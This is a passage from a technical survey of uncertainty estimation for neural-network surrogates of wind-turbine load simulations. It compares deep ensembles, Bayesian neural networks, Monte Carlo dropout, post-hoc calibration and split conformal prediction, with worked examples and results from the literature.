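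A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before seeing any data, updates it with the data to get a posterior, and averages the predictions over the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) shows that a deep ensemble does exactly this for one particular prior. In empirical Bayes, the analyst learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. If the prior can take any form, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on the weights that fit the training data best. These weights all fit equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of five perfectly trained networks corresponds to such a prior, with a probability of one fifth on each network and zero on everything else.

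The result is correct, but it's weak evidence that the disagreement is the right size. The same proof covers a single perfectly trained network, which corresponds to a prior with all its probability on one setting and has no disagreement. It also covers five networks with unequal weights. These give different intervals, and an engineer can't use the theorem to choose between them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the prior as particularly strong and say their goal is only to establish the connection.

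In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) doubt that disagreement adds anything a bigger network couldn't provide. They compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single network of the same general type that was four times as wide. The two had nearly the same overall error and improved on the original small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Since disagreement equals the expected improvement from averaging, Abe and colleagues conclude that it estimates how much a larger network would help. They also found that, among images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted data.

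*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this for a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier layers stay random. When such a network has more random features than training examples, and little or no regularisation, the average of infinitely many copies is the same function as one infinitely wide network. The variance between copies is then the expected squared difference between a copy and that wide network. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, and Dern and colleagues find that it generally has no frequentist or Bayesian interpretation. The proof doesn't carry over directly to real networks, because training also adjusts their earlier layers, but experiments with real networks on housing data showed a similar but weaker pattern.

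For a surrogate, I would put more weight on the results of Abe, Dern and their colleagues than on the two favourable theories, because those results describe what the spread responds to in networks like the ones engineers use. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions, but an assessor who reads the spread as lack of knowledge about the turbine is assuming something nobody has shown.

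### Larger networks disagree less

If disagreement measures the distance to a wider network, it should shrink as the ensemble's members get wider. Engineers would expect epistemic uncertainty to grow instead, since a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. He made the networks up to 128 times as wide and measured the gap between their average disagreement on clothing and their average disagreement on digits. The gap was 0.188 for the narrowest networks, 0.194 at twice the width and 0.100 at 128 times the width, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse.

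The chance that a random picture of clothing produced more disagreement than a random digit rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848, so the ranking of the pictures stayed about as good while the scale of the disagreement roughly halved. The ranking is good enough for an alarm that sends the most doubtful cases to a person, but the change in scale is a serious problem for an interval, which depends on the scale. Two teams could train surrogates on the same 25,515 wind-turbine simulations and report quite different epistemic uncertainty because one chose wider networks, even though both know the same things about the turbine.

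Kirsch suggests that a wide network is itself an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and the averages of the inner ensembles would differ little for the same reason as those of the two blade ensembles above. He used masks to extract ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. He notes that this result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

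Disagreement can also be misleadingly low when data are scarce. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about a thousand training images, disagreement fell as they added data, as it should. Below that, disagreement rose as they added data, so the ensembles with the least data had some of the lowest disagreement. In a second experiment with simpler networks, they found low disagreement where the networks were large and the data few. Many surrogates are also large networks trained on few examples, because each example may take a day to simulate. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. Kirsch's regression example has only four data points, and he built the ensembles of ensembles in it explicitly instead of widening the networks.

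### Bootstrapping and randomised priors

One reply to these objections is to make the members differ in more ways. With ordinary bootstrapping, the engineer gives each member a training set of the original size, drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. The spread then includes data variability, but each training set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. With 25,515 simulations, each member would be trained on about 16,100 of them, which is a waste if each simulation took a lot of computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and used the full data set for every member.

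Jain and Bates avoid most of this loss by giving every example a random positive weight that differs between members, so each member still trains on all the data. An engineer who only needs the total spread can give each member its own seed and weights without any extra training. For the turbine data, it would make sense to assign one weight to each wind condition rather than to each simulation. With separate weights for each simulation, a member that gives little weight to one of a condition's five turbulence patterns can still learn the condition from the other four.

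Another weakness of a standard ensemble is that nothing forces its members to disagree where there are no data. Randomised priors address this. In anchored ensembling, the engineer draws a random set of weights, called an anchor, for each member from a chosen prior and penalises the member for moving away from its anchor during training. The data outweigh the penalty for inputs like those in the training set. Elsewhere each member tends to keep some of its anchor's behaviour, so the predictions spread out. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Pearce and colleagues (2020) with showing that such an ensemble approximates Bayesian inference, which gives its disagreement a clearer meaning than that of a standard ensemble.

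The drawback is that the engineer now has to choose the prior. A wider prior gives a larger spread in predictions for 10-metre waves, and the engineer can't tell from simulations of 6-metre waves how wide it should be. It is also hard to translate what an engineer knows about drag or wakes into a distribution over network weights. A PCMM assessor would probably count the choice of prior as a strong assumption and ask the team to show how much the interval depends on it.

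Neither technique helps if the simulation is wrong, since every member is trained on it. If some members were trained on runs with a different wake model, the disagreement would also reflect the difference between the wake models. But if both wake models leave out the same physics, all the members will share the resulting error.

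## How well do Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout represent uncertainty?

The spread of a Bayesian neural network's predictions measures how much the prediction varies across all the weights that remain plausible after training. Disagreement within a deep ensemble has no such agreed meaning. However, the Bayesian spread depends on the choice of prior, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size.

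### Bayes' rule for network weights

To build a Bayesian neural network, an engineer needs a prior $p(w)$ over the weights $w$ and a likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

To predict an output $y$ for a new input $x$, the engineer averages the networks' predictions over the posterior:

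$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose only two settings of the weights were possible and the prior gave them equal probability. If setting A makes the training data three times as probable as setting B does, their posterior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. If A predicts a tower load of 100 meganewton-metres and B predicts 108, the weighted average is 102, and the standard deviation due to uncertainty about the weights is about 3.5. More data would usually favour one setting more strongly, which would reduce this standard deviation.

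A real network has thousands or millions of weights, and the integrals run over all of them. These integrals have no closed-form solution, and trying ten values for each of just 1,000 weights would require checking $10^{1000}$ combinations. Instead, people draw a manageable number of weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and average the resulting predictions.

### Three ways to approximate the posterior

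Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, in which every weight has its own bell curve and varies independently of the others. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second penalises distance from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the method doubles the number of parameters and adds significant work to both training and prediction. It also loses information, because weights in a real network can compensate for each other, with one rising if another falls.

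The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a network that has already been trained. The curvature of the training loss sets the curve's width. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data constrain that weight tightly and the curve is narrow. For a million weights, the full table of curvatures has a trillion entries, so people simplify it or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The last-layer version ignores uncertainty about everything the earlier layers compute.

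Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws settings of the weights from the posterior itself. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower, and records the particle's position at intervals. Its samples are correct if it runs for long enough. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run HMC for an image classifier. Each sample took about an hour, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The single network they compared it with took 500 passes to train.

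They then measured how closely cheaper methods reproduced the HMC predictions on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs:

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Average distance from HMC's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

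The HMC row compares one run with two others, so it gives a rough limit on how close any method could come to the Bayesian answer. The deep ensemble came closer than mean-field inference did, although only mean-field inference is designed to approximate that answer. A team that reports a "Bayesian" interval should therefore name the approximation, because readers can tell little from the label alone about how close the interval is to the exact one.

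HMC may be practical for a small surrogate. On five regression problems, Izmailov and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units between the inputs and the output, and collected only 90 samples for each problem. HMC typically did better than the alternatives, often by a good margin. However, it can still miss important regions of the posterior. In the CIFAR-10 run, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check, but some weights clearly failed it.

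### What a prior over weights says about the physics

The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero. It doesn't encode beliefs about drag, or about whether the load rises with wave height, because those beliefs concern the function the network computes. The prior affects that function only through the network's architecture.

Giving every weight a prior standard deviation of 1 can produce absurdly large outputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider a network with this prior and four hidden layers of 50 units. Before training, its output has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while the data are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the loads in the training set vary by about 10 meganewton-metres, a load of 10,000 meganewton-metres would be unremarkable under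 this prior. One remedy is to divide the prior variance of each layer's weights by the number of inputs the layer receives.

The same problem occurs in classifiers. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights from the standard prior and applied the resulting networks to real photographs. A typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the photograph showed. An engineer can run a similar check by drawing a hundred networks from the prior and plotting load against wave height for each. If most of the curves are physically impossible, the prior is wrong, even if its formula looks neutral.

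Izmailov and colleagues are less concerned about priors and conclude that the architecture matters more. On a collection of film reviews, three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. This is reassuring for test cases that resemble the training data, but less so for waves higher than any in the training set. The same study found that most weights had nearly the same standard deviation after training as before. Since the data had hardly narrowed the distributions of these weights, the prior can still determine much of the interval in unfamiliar conditions.

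### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a form of regularisation. On each training pass, the computer sets a random selection of units to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping this randomness switched on after training:

1. Train the network with dropout before every layer of weights, and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
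2. Run the trained network $T$ times on the new input, with a fresh random selection of units each time.
3. Take the average of the outputs $\hat y_t$ as the prediction.
4. Take the variance of the outputs, plus a constant for noise, as the uncertainty.

For a single output, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)^2, \qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

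Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $N$ the number of training examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. The length-scale $l$ is part of the prior and expresses how quickly the function is likely to vary. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Anyone who already has a network trained with dropout can apply the method without retraining.

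Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so switching units off at random defines a probability distribution over weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that dropout training brings this distribution close, in KL divergence, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of the statistical method Jakeman and colleagues use as an example. Under this interpretation, Monte Carlo dropout is variational inference with an unusual choice of $q$. However, Foong and colleagues note that the dropout objective is not strictly the variational one.

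On ten regression problems, dropout gave the true values a higher probability than two specialised Bayesian methods did. Deep ensembles later did better still on most of the same problems. Dropout's uncertainty away from the data depends partly on the network's activation function, which few engineers would regard as an assumption about uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicted beyond them. The uncertainty kept growing in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off.

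### Does more data narrow the dropout interval?

Suppose one unit contributes an average of 10 meganewton-metres to the predicted load, and the dropout rate $r$ is 0.1. The unit contributes nothing on 10% of the runs and, after the usual rescaling, 11.1 on the rest. The standard deviation of its contribution is

$$10\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}} = 10\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}} \approx 3.3$$

This formula does not include the number of training simulations, so the standard deviation is 3.3 whether the engineer fitted the unit to 25 simulations or 25,515. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. For example, the standard error of an average halves when the number of independent measurements quadruples.

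Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made a general version of this objection in 2018. As Foong and colleagues report it, copying every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, and in a linear model the uncertainty does not fall as the data grow, if the dropout rate and the weight decay stay fixed. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and inputs $x_{nj}$, one can see why by averaging the training loss over the random selections:

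$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \frac{r}{1-r}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_j w_j^2x_{nj}^2 + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

The middle of the three terms is the variance that dropout adds to the predictions. If every data point is duplicated, none of the terms changes, so training finds the same weights and the interval keeps the same width.

Foong and colleagues point out that, for a fixed prior, the weight decay $\lambda$ should shrink as the data grows. This removes the exact invariance but barely changes the width. Even when $\lambda$ is zero, the first two terms still lead to non-zero weights, and the standard deviation of each contribution is still a third of its size.

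Concrete dropout, a 2017 method by Gal, Hron and Kendall, better answers Osband's complaint that the interval need not narrow. It lets training choose the dropout rate. The training objective includes a term that favours rates near one half, but the term's influence falls in proportion to $1/N$, so with more data the fit matters relatively more and the rate can fall. At a rate of 0.01, the standard deviation in the example is about 1.0 instead of 3.3. However, the method does not ensure that the interval narrows at the right speed.

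The one-unit example also exaggerates the problem for large networks. If 100 units contribute 0.1 meganewton-metres each and drop out independently, the total is still 10, but its standard deviation is only 0.33. Training can shift the weights towards spreading the output across many units in this way. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different uncertainties but ended with almost the same one. But this adjustment responds to the noise that dropout adds, and more data does not necessarily strengthen it. A team can check its surrogate by training it on half the simulations, then on all of them, and seeing whether the interval narrows.

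### No extra uncertainty between clusters of data

Suppose the team has simulated many sea states with waves of about 2 metres and many with waves of about 6 metres, but none in between. The interval should widen at 4 metres. Foong and colleagues prove that some approximations cannot produce this widening, no matter how the engineer trains them.

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With Monte Carlo dropout that never drops inputs, the variance at any point on the straight line between two others cannot exceed the larger of their variances. With mean-field inference, if the line passes through the centre of the scaled data and the point is nearer the centre than the other two, its variance cannot exceed the sum of theirs. If the standard deviation is 1 at both 2 and 6 metres, it can be at most 1 at 4 metres with dropout and about 1.4 with mean-field inference.

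The reason is easiest to see for dropout. The output is a sum of hidden units $h_i(x)$ multiplied by independent random weights $w_i$, plus a constant $b$, so its variance is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is flat on one side and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so between any two points it can't rise above the higher endpoint. Both approximations exclude the dependence between weights that could let their effects cancel near the data but not between the clusters. A better prior or a learned dropout rate does not remove this limitation.

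Foong and colleagues fitted networks of 50 hidden units to two clusters of points to find out whether the approximation or the Bayesian model was at fault. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide Bayesian network both gave markedly more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at the data.

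The theorems do not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, either approximation can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances. But in their experiments, training did not find the right pattern, and the standard deviation between the data clusters was often about a tenth of the correct value. Even when they started from a network with the correct uncertainty, further mean-field training removed it.

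The failure also matters when a team uses uncertainty to decide which simulation to run next. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 records about ship propulsion. They started with five random records, then repeatedly added the one with the largest predicted variance, 50 times in all. The table gives the resulting test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

| Method | Hidden layers | Records chosen at random | Records chosen by uncertainty |
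|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, exact inference | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mean-field inference | 1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Infinitely wide network, exact inference | 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Mean-field inference | 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

With one hidden layer, selecting data by the approximate uncertainties worked much worse than selecting it at random. Mean-field inference never selected anything from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four layers, it did about as well as random selection, while exact inference cut the error by more than a factor of three.

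Later work has produced more flexible approximations but has not overturned these results. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg describe dropout with learnable distributions, methods that drop single connections instead of whole units, and MultiSWAG, which fits a bell curve around each of several independently trained networks. They still conclude that variational methods and dropout tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, because these methods explore only one group of similar solutions.

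### Posteriors that predict better when sharpened

A poor interval may come from the approximation, but the posterior itself may also be poor. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by raising the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature sharpens it, as if the engineer had seen each example $1/T$ times and had also started with a stronger prior. For a weight with a Gaussian posterior, a temperature of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times smaller.

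If the prior and likelihood were right, the ordinary posterior, which has a temperature of 1, should predict best. Wenzel and colleagues found that lower temperatures, which sharpen the posterior into what they call a cold posterior, gave better predictions for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for a network that judged whether film reviews were positive. The image classifier did best at temperatures below 0.1, and the review classifier between about 0.01 and 0.2. In both cases the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, and sharpening also reduced the expected calibration error.

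They then looked for the cause. Diagnostics showed no serious errors in the sampling method, which agreed with HMC on small artificial problems. They extrapolated that even infinitely many samples would not have closed the gap. They also suspected the prior, but changing its width did not remove the effect.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that gains from low temperatures are neither surprising nor discouraging. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) suggests that common priors assume far too much noise in the labels. People have carefully checked the labels in standard image collections, so relabelling a picture would reveal little, and a cold posterior reflects this better. Many surrogates also learn from data with little noise, because a deterministic simulation always returns the same load for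 the same inputs.

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. There is no simple way to count these copies in Bayes' rule. The effect disappeared when the researchers switched augmentation off in Wenzel's code. With HMC at a temperature of 1, their Bayesian networks beat both single networks and ensembles of 50 networks.

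That explanation does not apply to the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use augmentation there. Izmailov and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy on the reviews, but they used a prior with a variance of 1/40 instead of 1, which may explain part of the difference. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) still treats the effect as real in regression and classification. It proposes choosing the temperature by maximising a likelihood function, which avoids repeating the compute-intensive sampling at many temperatures.

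This later work suggests that the cold posterior effect comes more from a wrong prior or likelihood than from a defect in Bayesian inference. The cause makes little practical difference to a credibility assessment. Either way, a team that sharpens its posterior has fitted the width of its interval to data, and a width fitted to 2-metre waves may not suit 6-metre waves. The team should therefore report the temperature and how it chose it.

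### When accurate Bayesian averaging makes predictions worse

A more accurate approximation of the posterior can also make predictions worse when the inputs change. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. This is a covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the relation between input and output stays the same. Averaged over all corruptions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) classified 70.9% of the images correctly and a single network 71.0%, although HMC had been six percentage points more accurate on clean images. Mean-field inference, which approximates the posterior less accurately than HMC, reached 75.4%.

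In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that the Bayesian average classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 69% for a single network. When they added fog to images of handwritten digits or changed the brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

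Their explanation is that the training data leave some weights unconstrained. The corner pixels of the digit images are always black, which is stored as zero. The weights attached to them always multiply zero, so they don't affect the fit, and their posterior equals their prior. When noise lights up a corner, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies that pixel by a random weight and passes the result on. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes these weights to zero, so the network ignores the corner.

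Any fixed linear relation between inputs has the same effect. Suppose that in every training simulation, the wave height in metres is one fifth of the wind speed in metres per second. A first-layer unit adds $w_1 \times$ wind speed and $w_2 \times$ wave height. If $w_1$ rises by $0.2a$ and $w_2$ falls by $a$, the sum stays the same for every training example, so the data contain no information about $a$. Now suppose swell from a distant storm brings 4-metre waves in a 10 m/s wind. The same change in weights now changes the sum by $2a - 4a = -2a$, and $a$ is a random draw from the prior.

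This behaviour is partly useful for the turbine. Fog has no bearing on which digit someone wrote, so a network should ignore it. But an unfamiliar combination of wind and waves may well change the load, and a single network that ignores the difference would give the engineer no warning. The Bayesian network's predictions would spread out, as they should. However, the width of the spread would come from the prior, and doubling the prior's standard deviation would double the random term $2a$. The average prediction could also shift, because later layers respond unevenly to positive and negative changes.

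Izmailov and colleagues found that heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem and that cold posteriors helped only slightly on average. They therefore propose a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs never vary, and report better accuracy under shift. Gillis and Trappenberg say the choice of prior was still under-examined in 2026. Using the proposed prior in a surrogate would mean assuming that the load hardly depends on combinations of wind and waves that nobody has simulated, so the interval would be narrow for those combinations despite the lack of evidence.

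## What does post-hoc calibration guarantee?

The spread of a deep ensemble's predictions depends partly on the size of its networks, and the spread of a Bayesian neural network's predictions depends partly on its prior, so an engineer has little reason to expect either method to give intervals of the right width. In post-hoc calibration, the engineer compares the network's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors on held-out data and adjusts the predictions of uncertainty to match, without considering where the uncertainty comes from.

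### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured how well the confidence of image and text classifiers matched their accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically between 4% and 10%, and the networks tended to be overconfident. One likely cause is that training continues after a network classifies almost every training example correctly, when the main way to reduce the training loss further is to raise the network's confidence.

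The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score $z_k$ by the same number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network gives "blade intact" a raw score (or logit) of 2 and "blade cracked" a score of 0. Softmax turns these into a confidence of 0.88 that the blade is intact. At a temperature of 2 the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.73. The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the correct labels in the held-back data the highest probability. (This temperature acts only on the outputs and has nothing to do with the one that sharpens a Bayesian posterior.)

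Because the largest score stays the largest, the predicted class never changes, and neither does the accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections, including matrix scaling, which lets every adjusted score depend on all the raw scores:

| Data | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
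| Birds (photographs, 200 species) | 9.2% | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| 20 News (news articles) | 8.0% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Reuters (news articles) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Matrix scaling overfitted badly because it had about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes and only 5,000 held-back images to fit them. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error with one parameter. It may help less with newer networks, which Gillis and Trappenberg report are often better calibrated before any correction.

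With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. If the network is more confident about a broken sensor's signal than about a normal one, it will remain so at any temperature. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-back and test data all come from the same distribution. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) study object detection for self-driving cars. They object that standard calibrators apply the same correction to every input and fail when the data distribution changes. Their method varies the temperature with how closely the network's internal features resemble those from training.

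### Rescaling the uncertainty of a predicted load

For a network that predicts a load with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the counterpart of temperature scaling is variance scaling. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, multiply every standard deviation by one factor $s$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best factor for $m$ held-back cases has a simple formula, which Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, derive:

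$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

If the errors on held-back simulations are typically twice the stated standard deviation, $s$ is 2, and an interval of 92 to 108 meganewton-metres widens to 84 to 116.

The factor is often above 1 because the network learns its standard deviations from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data. Laves and colleagues found this in Monte Carlo dropout networks on four medical tasks, such as estimating a patient's age from a hand scan. Applying one factor to the sum of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty worked better than using a small correction network, which tended to overfit the calibration data. Some training methods leave little to correct. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), a study of models for the forces between atoms, reports factors close to 1 for networks that had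 learned their variances by maximising the probability of the data.

Variance scaling multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same factor, so it can't correct standard deviations that are too large in some conditions and too small in others. If they are twice the right size in calm seas and half the right size in storms, any factor that improves one makes the other worse. The predicted distribution also remains a bell curve, even where the real errors are skewed or have long tails.

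Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, drop the bell curve and recalibrate the quantiles. A 95% quantile is the value that a load should stay below 95% of the time. If only 80 of 100 held-back loads lie below the stated 95% quantile, the method relabels it as the 80% quantile. To find a limit that holds 95% of the time, the engineer looks for the stated quantile that 95 of the 100 loads stay below, which might be the one the network labels 99.9%. Doing this at every level gives a curve from stated to observed probabilities, which Kuleshov and colleagues fit with isotonic regression, a method that only requires that the curve never falls.

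Recalibration reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network on all eight standard data sets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. The error here is the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. The method is guaranteed to produce calibrated quantiles only with enough independent data from a single distribution.

Levi and colleagues showed that uncertainty estimates can pass this test perfectly even when they are unrelated to the actual errors, which is a more serious problem. In their example, the true values follow a standard bell curve, while the network outputs distributions with random widths unrelated to the input. Some are too wide and others too narrow, but these mismatches cancel out over the whole data set, so every quantile holds exactly as often as predicted. An engineer who used these widths to decide which predictions to double-check would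 do no better than picking at random.

Levi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. Among all predictions with the same predicted standard deviation, the mean squared error should equal the square of that standard deviation, so it should be 25 when the standard deviation is 5. But a network that outputs the same standard deviation for every input can still meet this definition, so they also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

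Neither definition requires calibration for particular inputs. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) observes that post-hoc methods aim for calibration on average or for each level of stated uncertainty, and omit calibration for given input features, which users depend on. An engineer wants to know whether the intervals are reliable in 6-metre waves, but cases with the same stated uncertainty may come from very different sea conditions.

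### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction differs from these methods in having a guarantee that holds for any number of calibration cases, without a bell curve or any other assumption about the shape of the errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a surrogate it works as follows:

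1. Train the network $f$ on part of the data and set aside $n$ other cases for calibration.
2. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is larger when the prediction fits worse. The simplest is the absolute error, $|y-f(x)|$.
3. Compute the score of every calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable share of misses. Take the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ of the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $\hat q$.
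5. For a new input $x$, report every value of $y$ whose score is at most $\hat q$. With the absolute error, this is the interval $f(x)\pm\hat q$.

For 90% coverage with 99 calibration scores, the 90th smallest score sets the half-width of the interval, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 7 meganewton-metres and the network predicts a load of 100, the interval runs from 93 to 107.

The guarantee is

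$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y_{\text{new}}\text{ lies in the interval}\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new case and the 99 calibration cases are all of the same kind, the new case's score, which is not yet known, is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 among the 100 scores. The true load falls inside the interval exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90 in 100.

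Here, cases are "of the same kind" if they are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works or how well it performs, so the guarantee also holds for a badly trained network.

The counting argument also determines the smallest usable calibration set. For 90% coverage with eight cases, the method needs the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. Nine cases are enough for 90% coverage, and 99 are enough for 99%.

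Exchangeability is easy to violate by accident. The simulations of Bellini and colleagues include five turbulence patterns for each wind condition. If an engineer split these simulations randomly into training and calibration sets, most calibration cases would share a wind condition with training cases, and the network's errors on them would be smaller than its errors in a new wind condition. The engineer could avoid this by holding back whole wind conditions and scoring one simulation from each.

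### Adding an ensemble or dropout to the score

With the absolute error as the score, the interval has the same width for every input. Dividing the error by an uncertainty estimate $u(x)$ lets the width vary. The score is then $|y-f(x)|/u(x)$ and the interval is $f(x)\pm\hat q\,u(x)$. Angelopoulos and Bates list the variance across an ensemble and the variance under dropout as candidates for $u$. Another option is to train a network to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles directly, then move both limits outwards or inwards by an amount computed from the calibration data.

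A calibration score compares the prediction with the true value, so it includes errors that all members of an ensemble share, which their disagreement doesn't measure. If all five members predict loads 2 meganewton-metres too low on the calibration cases as well as on new ones, the interval widens to allow for the error.

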